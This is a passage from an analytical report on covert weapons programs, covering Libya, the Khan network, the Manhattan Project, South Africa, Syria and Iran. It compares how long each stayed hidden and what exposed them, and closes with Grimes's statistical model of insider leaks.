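Libya's records and interviews with its officials helped the IAEA trace the Khan network's work for Libya to 13 countries, from Liechtenstein to South Korea. Salama credits Libya's disclosures with forcing Pakistan to act against Khan. The disclosures were probably not decisive on their own, because the CIA had confronted President Musharraf with its evidence in September 2003, but they made denial much harder. In an interview published on January 4, 2004, Saif al-Islam Gaddafi said that Libya had bought a bomb design from the network.

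The bomb documents reportedly arrived in two plastic bags from a Pakistani clothing shop called Good Looks Tailor, and described an old Chinese warhead. Libya said it had never checked whether they were useful. This surprised IAEA inspectors, given how much Libya was spending on enrichment, but they found no sign of work on a weapon. They were more worried about copies elsewhere. Members of the network also had weapon information, much of it in electronic form and easy to copy.

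Libya's December 2003 account left out some of its dealings with Khan's network. Libya said it had decided in 1995 to pursue centrifuges, but in 2007 members of the network told the IAEA of earlier contacts. Libya then admitted that Khan had offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984, three years before his first known sale to Iran. A Libyan official had turned him down because the work seemed too demanding. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* points out that this moved the first contact back by about a decade.

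Libya made a deal with Khan around 1990 and received some drawings and parts in January 1991. Its officials thought they had overpaid. United Nations sanctions in 1992 helped keep much of the remaining equipment in storage in Dubai, and Iranian scientists later received some of it.

Another supplier, an intermediary who had assisted with Libya's chemical weapons, also offered the country nuclear technology in the 1980s, including designs for a plant to separate plutonium. The IAEA found some of the engineers who had worked on the designs in 1986. They had known that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but nobody had told them who the client was.

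Investigators never established where Libya's uranium gas came from. American and British intelligence officials told the Malaysian police that Pakistan had shipped "enriched" uranium gas to Libya in 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*. But the August 2004 edition of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* reports that the large cylinder Libya received in 2001 held natural uranium. In March 2005 the White House said the gas had come from North Korea. The IAEA compared the gas's impurities with those of known materials and found no match.

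### Why Gaddafi gave up the programs

Bush administration officials gave much of the credit to the invasion of Iraq. Libya made its approach just before the invasion began and its announcement six days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Gaddafi reportedly told the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, "I saw what happened in Iraq, and I was afraid." His interest in a deal also seemed to fade after he agreed in principle to the expert visit in September 2003, as American forces were meeting serious resistance in Iraq, which fits the idea that fear was one of his motives.

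But Libya had been looking for a way out of its isolation long before 2003. In 1992 Libyan officials told Gary Hart, a former US senator, that everything would be on the table if Washington agreed to talk. Martin Indyk, a former Clinton administration official, wrote in 2004 that Libya had offered to give up its chemical weapons during secret talks in May 1999. The Americans wanted Libya to settle the Lockerbie case first. (Libyan agents were accused of bombing an airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in 1988, which killed 270 people.)

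Indyk's account is good evidence that Gaddafi was willing to bargain before the Iraq war, but weaker evidence that he was ready to give up the nuclear program. Salama says the 1999 offer covered all of Libya's weapons programs, while the Arms Control Association mentions only chemical weapons. In 2000, Libya ordered thousands of centrifuges. Chemical weapons would have been easier to trade away, since Libya had stopped making mustard gas in 1990.

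Sanctions gave Gaddafi a reason to bargain because they kept Libya from importing the equipment it needed to expand oil production. The United Nations suspended its sanctions in 1999, after Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects, and lifted them in September 2003, after Libya agreed to pay compensation. The United States kept its own sanctions, partly because of Libya's weapons. The Center for American Progress, a Washington research group, argued that containment, sanctions and diplomacy had changed Libya's behavior. But sanctions alone do not explain why Libya renounced its programs in 2003, because it had continued its nuclear program under sanctions for years.

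Participants disagree about what Washington promised. Flynt Leverett, a former White House official, wrote that it explicitly offered to lift U.S. sanctions if Libya disarmed. Joseph said he refused to bargain, but he assured the Libyans that disarmament would remove a major obstacle to better relations. These positions may not have been far apart in practice.

*They Will Laugh at Us* argues that the United States also had to stop seeking Gaddafi's overthrow before pressure could work. A ruler who expects an attack whatever he does has little reason to disarm. This fits the message Saif al-Islam brought to London, whose main request was for the regime's safety.

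The WMD Commission called the seizure of the *BBC China*'s cargo a critical factor in Libya's decision. A senior intelligence official had told reporters in December 2003 that it did not trigger the decision, since talks were already under way. Both accounts fit the timing, because the seizure came after the talks had begun but while they were stalled, and the first expert visit soon followed. Some observers suspected that Libya had revealed the shipment to show good faith. That seems unlikely, since the CIA was already watching the network and had little need of a Libyan tip.

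In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2016) writes that Libya's nuclear program failed "over and over again" for three decades. Iraq, by contrast, came close to a bomb. She argues that dictators who rule through personal power in weak states often lack the institutions to manage a nuclear program, even with extensive foreign help. The unassembled equipment in Libya is strong evidence for her view. Libya had bought thousands of parts from a willing supplier, but it lacked the organization and skilled people to make good use of them.

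The program had been failing since the 1980s, and Gaddafi had responded by buying more equipment. Failure made the program less valuable to him but does not explain why he abandoned it in 2003. Sanctions and diplomacy better explain why he wanted an agreement, while the threat of attack and the seizure of the centrifuge parts help explain why he accepted one that autumn.

### The munitions Libya kept

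In September 2004 the American official responsible for verification told Congress that the work in Libya was "essentially complete." The WMD Commission was more cautious the following year. *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns*, an article in The New York Sun, quotes the commission's warning that "important questions remain" about Libya's weapons programs.

Rebels killed Gaddafi on October 20, 2011. Less than two weeks later, Libya's new authorities told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention, about two stockpiles that Gaddafi's government had never declared. Inspectors visited in January 2012 to check them.

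The Arms Control Association's chronology gives no separate total for the hidden stock, but its other figures suggest about 1.6 tonnes of mustard. In May 2013 Libya still had 1.6 tonnes loaded into projectiles, bombs and bomb cartridges. The government had declared only unfilled bombs in 2004, so the loaded weapons almost certainly came from the hidden stockpiles. They account for nearly all of the difference between the 24.7 tonnes of mustard declared in 2004 and the total of about 26.3 tonnes in 2013.

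This was a small part of Libya's mustard, but it was already in weapons, while the declared mustard was in leaking jugs. The discovery also showed that American experts had wrongly believed aerial bombs were Libya's only means of delivering the agent.

The experts had reason to trust Libya's declaration. Officials had shown them sites that Western intelligence did not know about and had declared about 2,000 tonnes of ordinary industrial chemicals that they could probably have left out. But openness about one part of a program does not prove that a declaration is complete. It is unclear whether Gaddafi ordered officials to keep the filled munitions or they kept them without telling him.

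Destroying the chemical weapons took far longer than removing the nuclear equipment. In 2007 Libya canceled a contract for an American incinerator, and it did not begin destroying its mustard agent until October 2010. It had destroyed about 54 percent of the declared stock when equipment failures and the uprising stopped the work in February 2011. In January 2014 Libya finished destroying its mustard, including the weapons found in 2011. Danish ships took the remaining ingredients to Germany in 2016, and the OPCW confirmed in January 2018 that they had been destroyed.

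### The four dates

| | Chemical program | Nuclear program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Start* | 1984 | Early 1980s |
| *First suspicion* | No later than 1989 | Late 1990s, for enrichment |
| *Confident assessment* | 1989 for its existence; 2004 for its scale | About 2001 |
| *Public exposure* | 1989 | December 2003 |

We date the chemical program from the year Libya hired companies to build the Rabta plant. That plant stayed hidden from the public for about five years, and the one at Tarhuna for only about two. Libya kept its filled chemical munitions secret until 2011, despite cooperating with inspectors for more than seven years.

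The date when American intelligence agencies became confident that Libya had a nuclear weapons program is approximate because much of their intelligence is still classified. By 2001 they knew that Khan's network was supplying Libya, and they took the program seriously enough to revise their estimate of when Libya might produce a bomb. Governments had suspected Libya's nuclear ambitions much earlier because Gaddafi had tried to buy nuclear weapons from other countries in the 1970s.

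Libya's enrichment work escaped American notice for about 15 years and stayed hidden from the IAEA and the public for more than 20, but for much of that time there was little to discover. American intelligence noticed the program within about five years of its revival in 1995, and the public learned of it eight years after the revival.

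## Four other nuclear programs as a check: the Manhattan Project, South Africa, Syria and Iran

Biopreparat, stealth aircraft, Iraq, the Khan network and Libya are a small sample, so any pattern they share could come from the choice of cases. Four more nuclear programs provide a check because they differ widely in size and in how they came to light. The Manhattan Project employed more people than any of those five and was kept secret from wartime enemies. South Africa dismantled its bombs before disclosing that it had built them. An air strike destroyed Syria's secret reactor. Iran's two main enrichment plants became public before either was running.

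### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build the atomic bomb grew from plans on paper in late 1942 to 125,310 workers in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates from hiring records that about half a million people in all, or one in every 250 Americans, had worked on the bomb by the end of the war. At the two largest sites, 17 to 20 percent of the construction workers left in an average month, taking what they knew with them. Most knew very little because the project was strictly compartmentalized, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

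The project's security officers still investigated more than 1,500 leaks, most of them apparently accidental, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). In 1943 the officers heard that Protestant ministers in the South were preaching about the energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

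In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, Wellerstein (2013) considers a March 1944 column in the *Cleveland Press* the most serious press leak. The columnist, back from a vacation in New Mexico, described a closely guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos and named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director. He did not know its purpose and repeated local guesses about poison gas, explosives and a beam that could stop aircraft engines. Wartime press censorship was voluntary, so officials could not punish the newspaper, but they persuaded *Time* magazine to drop a related story. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered having the columnist drafted until he learned that the man was in his sixties.

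Germany seems to have made almost nothing of these leaks. In early 1945 German intelligence radioed an agent in the United States, who was secretly working for the FBI, to ask where the Americans made heavy water and how their laboratories protected people from radiation. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, points out that the questions did not mention enrichment, and that whoever wrote them did not know the Americans had already built huge reactors that needed no heavy water. That August, the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists as they heard about Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, one of Germany's leading physicists, suggested that some American "dilettante" had bluffed the authorities. The recordings are imperfect evidence, because the scientists may have suspected the microphones and some said little, but the radio questions support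 the same conclusion.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and that nobody was citing his own discovery. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. German scientists could see the same gap in the journals, but they believed they led the field and apparently did not look into it. Germany's spy networks in the United States were also badly compromised. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014) finds that the Soviet Union infiltrated the Manhattan Project, while Germany and Japan did not.

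According to Högselius and Klüppelberg, Soviet intelligence learned of British and American interest in a fission weapon soon after June 1941, before the Manhattan Project formally existed. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money on a dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. Material from the British spy John Cairncross and from a source inside the British project reduced his doubts. Stalin began a small bomb program in late 1942 or early 1943, partly because of such reports.

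At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass, Theodore Hall and Oscar Seborer. Groves's security officers listened to telephone calls and read mail there but caught none of them (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*). The project's own 1944 history stated that prompt action had kept foreign spies from getting any substantial information (Federation of American Scientists, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). The public knew of only two of the four until 1995. Klehr and Haynes (2019, *Project SOLO and the Seborers*) were the first to identify Seborer publicly, using FBI files. The FBI had learned about him in 1955 through an informant in the American Communist Party.

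Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and German spies did not, mainly because more people inside it wanted to help the Soviet Union. The Los Alamos spies were employees with legitimate access who volunteered, and Fuchs and Hall seem to have acted mostly out of ideology. The Soviet Union was also an ally, which probably made spying for it easier to justify. Few people with such access sympathized with Nazi Germany, and several of the project's leading scientists had fled fascism. Compartmentation was also weakest at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had insisted on weekly meetings where senior scientists could discuss each other's work, because he thought they could not solve the hardest problems otherwise.

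### South Africa

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and destroyed them. No other country has dismantled a nuclear arsenal it built itself. South Africa made six weapons in the 1970s and 1980s and scrapped them in 1990 and 1991, according to *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001).

Foreign governments had suspected a South African weapons program for almost 16 years. In July 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union sent a second satellite for a closer look, then asked the United States to help stop the test. Hansen writes that US intelligence had not noticed the site but confirmed the Soviet finding once it knew where to look. In 1974, American analysts had judged that South Africa was unlikely to seek a bomb unless one of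 its neighbors seriously threatened it.

The pictures showed that South Africa had a test site, but not that it had a weapon. Later clues did not settle whether it had one. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, and experts argued for years over whether a nuclear explosion had caused it. In 1997 a newspaper quoted a South African minister as confirming a joint test with Israel, but his office then said he had spoken only of a "strong rumor."

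The political scientist Vipin Narang calls South Africa the only country to have built a bomb by "hiding." In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, he says the United States had little concrete information, partly because it watched the Southern Hemisphere less closely. South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, had even hinted at the program in 1981, when he told American leaders that the country had growing nuclear "capacities." The public knew even less because the US government obscured what it knew.

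RAND's study of deception argues that secrecy alone does not explain such failures. It contends that in South Africa, Iraq and India, thousands of people took part in coordinated deceptions that lasted for years and confused American analysts. The study distinguishes these from military deception, which tries to mislead an enemy about a campaign or a battle. It offers analysts a framework for sorting the visible signs of a program, judging whether a government is practicing long-term deception, and choosing where to look next.

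It is hard to know how much South African deception contributed to the American failure, because Hansen attributes that failure both to effective concealment and to the low priority that US intelligence gave the country. Even modest concealment can succeed when nobody is looking very hard. RAND's method could also lead analysts to repeat the mistake they made over Iraq in 2002, when they expected deception and saw it everywhere. The method is safest where analysts already have physical clues to investigate, as they did in South Africa after 1977.

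Hansen also writes that South Africa invited IAEA observers to watch it destroy the bombs. This conflicts with RAND's account and with the sequence of events. South Africa had finished dismantling the weapons before de Klerk disclosed them publicly, so inspectors could only check the story afterward. If he had said nothing, historians might still be debating whether South Africa ever built a bomb.

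### Syria

Around 2001 Syria began building a nuclear reactor near al-Kibar, in the desert close to the Euphrates. The reactor resembled the one at Yongbyon that North Korea used to make plutonium, and North Korea probably supplied the expertise. According to Hansen, the Syrians enclosed it in an ordinary-looking building with no external cables or cooling tower, so that satellite images would not reveal the reactor.

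US officials later said that by 2005 they had heard of a joint Syrian and North Korean project in the region. They said they then found a large building in satellite images, but the disguise kept them from identifying its purpose. In spring 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building during construction. They showed parts of a reactor that closely matched the North Korean design. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on September 6, 2007, when it was nearly complete.

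Both countries then kept quiet about what Israel had bombed. Syria cleared away the remains of the reactor before inspectors could visit. The US government said nothing officially until April 2008, when it published some of the photographs. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained that the United States and Israel should have told his agency much sooner. Israel officially acknowledged the strike only in 2018.

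Hansen considers the case a success because intelligence detected the program early, but that seems generous. Syria had been building for about six years, and without the photographs the reactor might have started up before anyone outside was sure what it was. After the strike, inspectors had to judge a demolished site, relying partly on intelligence from governments with their own interests in the matter. Several countries objected to this reliance in June 2011, when the IAEA's board referred Syria to the UN Security Council. The purpose of the plutonium remains uncertain. In 2008 US intelligence had high confidence that the building had held a reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because nobody had found a plant for separating the plutonium.

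### Iran

Iran never hid its interest in nuclear technology, and foreign governments suspected that it wanted weapons long before they knew where it was working on them. In 1992 Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told Congress that Iran was seeking a bomb and might have one by 2000. The CIA already knew of A. Q. Khan's first sale to Iran, but Hansen writes that it did not learn until 2000 how extensive the relationship had become.

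Iran built its main enrichment plant at Natanz, south of Tehran, with large underground halls for centrifuges. American analysts were watching the construction in 2001, and some concluded that Iran was doing secret nuclear work there. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed the plant publicly in August 2002. By then, US intelligence had known of the site for at least several months and perhaps more than a year. IAEA inspectors first saw the plant in February 2003. Iran still followed the IAEA's old reporting rule, which did not require it to declare an unfinished plant so early, so it could argue that it had broken no rule at Natanz. But it had failed to report other nuclear work, some of it nearly two decades old.

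Private analysts then used commercial satellite images to work out the plant's function, size and capacity, according to Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy*. Such analysts can also disprove claims, even from sources with a reputation for good information. In 2015 the opposition group that had earned such a reputation by revealing Natanz announced that Iran was hiding another nuclear facility in the basement of a company's office in Tehran. The company made identity cards, and within a week a team led by the researcher Jeffrey Lewis showed that the evidence was false. Satellite images showed no construction at the right time and none of the ventilation or electrical equipment that centrifuges need, and a computer model showed that the basement was too small. The group's photograph of a lead door, supposedly there to block radiation, had come from a commercial website.

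Iran built a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. President Barack Obama revealed it on September 25, 2009, alongside the leaders of Britain and France. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant four days earlier, probably because it had learned that those governments knew about it. American officials said they had been following the site for several years and had waited to reveal it until they were confident that it was an enrichment plant. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to supply a power reactor but enough to make material for about one bomb a year. The governments that knew about Fordow kept it secret from the public for longer than they had kept Natanz secret, but they still exposed it more than two years before it began enriching uranium.

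After the plants were found, it was still unclear what Iran intended to do with the uranium. In 2007 the US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped its weapons design work and secret enrichment in the fall of 2003, while its declared enrichment continued. Policymakers had been wary of the agencies' judgments since the mistakes over Iraq. Before publishing, the agencies reportedly had a separate team examine whether Iran had planted the new information, and the team concluded it had not. The agencies still thought Iran could probably make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015 if it chose to.

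Inspectors know roughly how much enriched uranium Iran had when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, including about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. When another war began in February 2026, they still had not been able to verify where the uranium was.

### The four dates

| | Manhattan Project | South Africa | Syria | Iran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Start* | 1942 | 1974 | About 2001 | 1987 |
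| *First suspicion* | 1941 (Soviet Union) | July 1977 | 2005 | By 1989 |
| *Confident assessment* | By mid-1945 (Soviet Union) | March 1993 | Mid-2007 | 2003 |
| *Public exposure* | August 1945 | March 1993 | April 2008 | August 2002 (Natanz); September 2009 (Fordow) |

The Soviet Union suspected a bomb effort before the Manhattan Project began, because British scientists were already studying the bomb in 1941. The date it became confident that the United States was building one is approximate because it depends on when Beria and Stalin came to trust their spies. Germany never reached that conclusion with confidence. The American public learned of the project, which had been secret for three years, when President Truman announced the Hiroshima bombing on August 6, 1945. Six days later the government published a technical account that left out the main secrets. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan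 Project* compares the project's size to that of the American automobile industry.

Hansen dates South Africa's decision to build a bomb to 1970, but de Klerk gave 1974 in his announcement. If the decision came in 1974, foreign governments suspected the program within about three years. South Africa kept its finished weapons secret for as long as it had them, and no outside intelligence service is known to have confirmed that they existed.

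Syria's reactor stayed hidden from Israel and the United States for about six years and from the public for about seven. Iran's enrichment program, which began with the purchase from Khan, stayed hidden from the CIA for at most two years and from the public for about 15. The Iranian figures don't cover Fordow, whose start date is disputed. Iran said it began building there in 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images of work at the site from as early as 2002.

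## How long concealment lasted and what ended it

Outsiders usually suspected the programs below within a few years, but took about a decade to understand them. The table gives the dates for each program. Where the record shows only that someone suspected a program by a certain date, suspicion may have begun earlier.

| Program | Start | First suspicion | Confident assessment | Public exposure | People | Decisive evidence |
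| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biopreparat | 1973 | By October 1979 | Late 1989 to May 1990 | April 1992 | 25,000 to 40,000 | A defector |
| US stealth aircraft | 1974 | 1975 | By August 1980 | August 1980 | Unknown | Press leaks, then official confirmation |
| Iraq, nuclear | Late 1981 | By June 1981 | September 1991 | July 1991 | 10,000 to 27,000 | Documents that inspectors seized after a war |
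| Iraq, biological | 1985 | By April 1991 | Early 1995 | Summer 1995 | Unknown | Purchases that inspectors traced |
| Khan's exports | 1987 | By 1989 | March 2002 | February 2004 | Unknown | Agents in the network and intercepts |
| Libya, chemical | 1984 | By 1989 | 1989 for existence, 2004 for scale | 1989 | Unknown | Unclear, perhaps foreign contractors |
| Libya, nuclear | Early 1980s | Late 1990s | About 2001 | December 2003 | Unknown | Agents in Khan's network |
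| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 1941 (Soviet Union) | By mid-1945 (Soviet Union) | August 1945 | 125,000 at its peak | Spies inside the project |
| South Africa | 1974 | July 1977 | March 1993 | March 1993 | Thousands | The government's announcement |
| Syria | About 2001 | 2005 | Mid-2007 | April 2008 | Unknown | Photographs from inside the reactor building |
| Iran | 1987 | By 1989 | 2003 | August 2002 | Unknown | Inspection of a plant already found |

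### The answer depends on the audience

| Time from the start to | Shortest | Middle value | Longest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First suspicion | None (Manhattan Project; Iraq, nuclear) | 3 years | About 15 years (Libya, nuclear) |
| Confident assessment | 3 years (Manhattan Project) | 10 years | About 20 years (Libya, nuclear) |
| Public exposure | 3 years (Manhattan Project) | 10 years | More than 20 years (Libya, nuclear) |

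There are only eleven cases, and some are connected, since Libya and Iran both bought from Khan. Leaving out those two countries' nuclear programs does not change any of the medians. But if Libya's chemical program counts as understood only in 2004, when experts had seen its stocks, the median time to confident assessment rises from 10 years to 15.

In seven of the eleven cases, outsiders took longer to get from suspicion to a confident assessment than they had taken to become suspicious. The public usually found out soon after a rival became confident, and within about three years in every case.

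Rivals can differ greatly in how much they learn about the same program, as the Soviet Union and Germany did with the Manhattan Project, and as other countries did with Israel's nuclear program. The historians Avner Cohen and William Burr, quoted in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, date the American discovery of the Dimona site to the last months of 1960, more than five years after Israel had secretly committed itself to a nuclear program. Hansen writes that US intelligence was convinced by the late 1950s that Israel had a weapons program, perhaps before it had found the site. West Germany's foreign intelligence service still had no proof of Israeli weapons in 1985. In 1988, East German military intelligence announced that Israel had exactly 20 warheads, but East Germany's security ministry did not believe it.

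The figures also depend on what counts as the program. American stealth work as a whole was secret for six years, but the test aircraft Tacit Blue stayed secret for 18. Biopreparat became public after 19 years, while the Soviet military institutes it served are still closed.

### What gave suspicion and what gave certainty

The next table shows the source that seems to have mattered most in each case. Some of these choices are debatable because several sources usually contributed.

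| Source | First suspicion | Certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insiders, including leaks to the press | Stealth, Manhattan Project | Biopreparat, Khan's exports, Libya (nuclear), Manhattan Project, probably Syria |
| Inspectors | None | Iraq (both programs), Iran |
| The owner's own choice | None | Stealth, South Africa |
| Purchases | Iraq (nuclear) | None alone |
| Physical footprint | South Africa | None alone |
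| Accidents | Biopreparat | None |
| Unclear | Iraq (biological), Khan's exports, Libya (both programs), Syria, Iran | Libya (chemical) |

Insiders were the leading source of certainty about covert programs. Inspectors came second, but two of their three successes were in Iraq, which had lost a war and had to give them powers that no country grants in peacetime. The inspectors in Iraq also relied on an engineer who had fled and on intelligence from governments.

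The table understates the role of purchases in exposing programs. Iraq's order of 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium exposed its biological program, although only inspectors could demand an explanation for the order. Libya also bought from Khan, and the CIA learned of those purchases by recruiting the sellers.

Accidents rank last, because the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and the F-117 crash of 1986 aroused suspicion without settling anything.

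The public learned of seven of the eleven programs from the people who ran them or the governments responsible. Some of them had little choice by then. Khan confessed because the United States was about to publish its evidence, and Iraq admitted to biological weapons because inspectors had caught it lying. President Truman and South Africa's President de Klerk were much freer to choose when to disclose. Of the other four programs, foreign governments exposed Libya's chemical plant and Syria's reactor, inspectors exposed Iraq's nuclear program, and an Iranian exile group exposed Natanz.

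*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) observes that a change of leader can make disclosure easier. Boris Yeltsin admitted to a program that Mikhail Gorbachev's government had denied, and de Klerk dismantled bombs built under his predecessors. Neither leader had much reason to defend his predecessors' decisions.

### Do satellites only confirm what people reveal?

Hansen argues that in many cases only human sources have any chance of reaching the people or buildings that would show what is going on. This is close to the common view that people expose secret programs and satellites merely confirm them. The cases above mostly support that view when the question is what a site or activity is for. American analysts had pictures of Syria's reactor building, Iraq's Tarmiya plant and the roadblocks at Sverdlovsk, but misread or overlooked all three until other information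 explained them.

Foreign intelligence sometimes detected covert nuclear work before any insider revealed it. A Soviet satellite found South Africa's test site in 1977, and no insider is known to have confirmed the bombs before the government announced them. American analysts were already following construction at Yongbyon in North Korea when a 1989 CIA study identified what looked like a plutonium separation plant. Physical signs also revealed India's preparations for a nuclear test in 1995. Hansen says American intelligence spotted them by chance, and India called off the test after President Clinton telephoned its prime minister.

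Images work best on large, distinctive outdoor structures, such as a test shaft or a reactor with visible cooling equipment, and are much less useful for laboratories. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* similarly distinguishes, within a single program, between producing bomb material, which needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions, and the final work on the weapon, which can be done in small laboratories.

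Using both kinds of source also guards against errors in either one. Vladimir Pasechnik's account of Biopreparat was convincing partly because it explained a decade of earlier intelligence. The account of the Iraqi informant known as Curveball had no such support, and the trucks he described did not exist. According to Hansen, satellites and recruited spies together gave the United States a good understanding of China's help with Pakistan's nuclear program.

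### Evidence in hand

In at least five of the eleven cases, a government held important evidence before it accepted what the evidence meant. Two of these cases involved pictures of Tarmiya and Sverdlovsk. Two more were Khan's exports and Iran's own program, because the CIA knew of Khan's sale to Iran but believed it had led nowhere. The fifth was the Manhattan Project, where Lavrenti Beria at first distrusted his own spies' reports. South Africa may be a sixth. Even after American satellites had confirmed its test site, a US government study concluded that the country had no overriding reason to test.

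Research is divided on whether intelligence agencies habitually underrate secret programs, as these stories suggest. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery compared US estimates with what happened in 16 countries thought to have sought nuclear weapons. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of the study, found that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. It attributed this mainly to policy, and partly to culture and organization. Koch's *Weapons grade*, a 2010 article on Montgomery's work, reports nine overestimates, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery and Adam Mount later published the research as *Misestimation*.

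Alex Bollfrass's study, described in Good Authority, found instead that underestimates were the usual error. But Montgomery counted countries that seem to have wanted the bomb, while Bollfrass counted individual Cold War assessments, most of which were correct. An agency could track a country accurately for years and still exaggerate its progress when policymakers were most worried about it.

At least one of Montgomery's nine overestimates also looks less like an overestimate than it did in 2010. That year he doubted the American claim that North Korea had a developed program to enrich uranium, because the centrifuges it had got from Pakistan did not prove that it had one. That November, North Korean officials told American visitors that they had built and were running an enrichment plant. The Americans were right about where North Korea was heading, though this does not show how far it had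 got in 2002, when Washington first made the accusation.

A third study, *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), examined nearly 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of foreign governments' nuclear intentions, rather than their progress. It found that close to 80 percent of the assessments it could test were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s, which the study attributes to analysts learning from early failures.

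Analysts can also overcorrect after missing a program. American analysts missed most of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, then wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had weapons. Gordon describes the same swing in Britain before the Second World War, when officials accepted low estimates of German air strength for years and then, within months, accepted estimates that were too high.

The first American forecasts put the Soviet bomb years too late. US intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take 20 years, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Groves had seen how hard the work was but did not know how much of it Soviet spies had already copied.

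A program could continue after a rival discovered it, because even accurate intelligence often changed little. Sokolski (2018), in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*, reviewed eight cases with former officials and concluded that policymakers ignored or played down good intelligence "at least as often as not." They had other priorities in dealing with Israel and Pakistan, or saw no good way to stop the work. The United States acted quickly against South Korea in the 1970s, partly because Congress had recently caught the State Department wrongly denying that India had used American heavy water to make its first bomb.

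### A model of insider leaks

Insiders so often supply the decisive evidence that it would be useful to know how long a given number of people can keep a secret. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives a formula for estimating this. Grimes wanted to test claims like the one that the moon landing was faked, which would have required hundreds of thousands of people to stay silent.

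Suppose that each of N people has the same small chance, p, of exposing the secret in any year, whether deliberately or by mistake. The chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average rate at which leaks occur, and assumes that they come independently of each other. The probability of exposure within t years is then

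L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

When p is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on N multiplied by t, the total person-years, so doubling the staff is about as risky as doubling the time.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals, assuming that each had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Scandal | People | Years | Estimated p per person per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
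| The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld syphilis treatment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Faulty forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He used the lowest figure, about 4 in a million, to favor the secret-keepers. At that rate, a group can keep its risk of exposure below 5 percent for five years if it has at most about 2,500 members, or for ten years if it has at most about 1,250. The next table applies the formula to three groups, using the lowest and highest values of p.

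| People | Years | Chance of exposure, p = 4 in a million | Chance of exposure, p = 245 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30,000 | 17 | 85% | Almost certain |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% | Almost certain |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.8% | 35% |

Grimes's *Correction* (2016) does not affect these numbers. The original formula is right only if the number of people stays constant. If it changes, the yearly rates have to be added up over time, so that L = 1 − exp(−∫[1 − (1 − p)^N(t)] dt), integrating from the start to year t. The first version of the paper showed the risk of exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected form. This form is also needed for real weapons programs such as the Manhattan Project, which grew from almost nobody to 125,000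 people in under two years.

Even after the correction, the formula caps the yearly rate at 1, so the chance of exposure within a year never exceeds 63 percent, however many people know. The simpler expression 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt) has no such cap. It gives 87, 33 and 0.8 percent for the three groups at the lower p, so the cap makes little difference here.

The choice of inputs matters far more. The first group roughly matches Biopreparat from its founding to Pasechnik's defection, and 85 percent looks like a good prediction if every employee is counted. But most employees did not officially know that the work was offensive. At the Koltsovo institute, about 30 of 4,200 officially knew, and the same share of 30,000 people would be about 214. For 214 people over 17 years, the model gives about a 1 percent chance of exposure with the lowest p and 58 percent with the highest.

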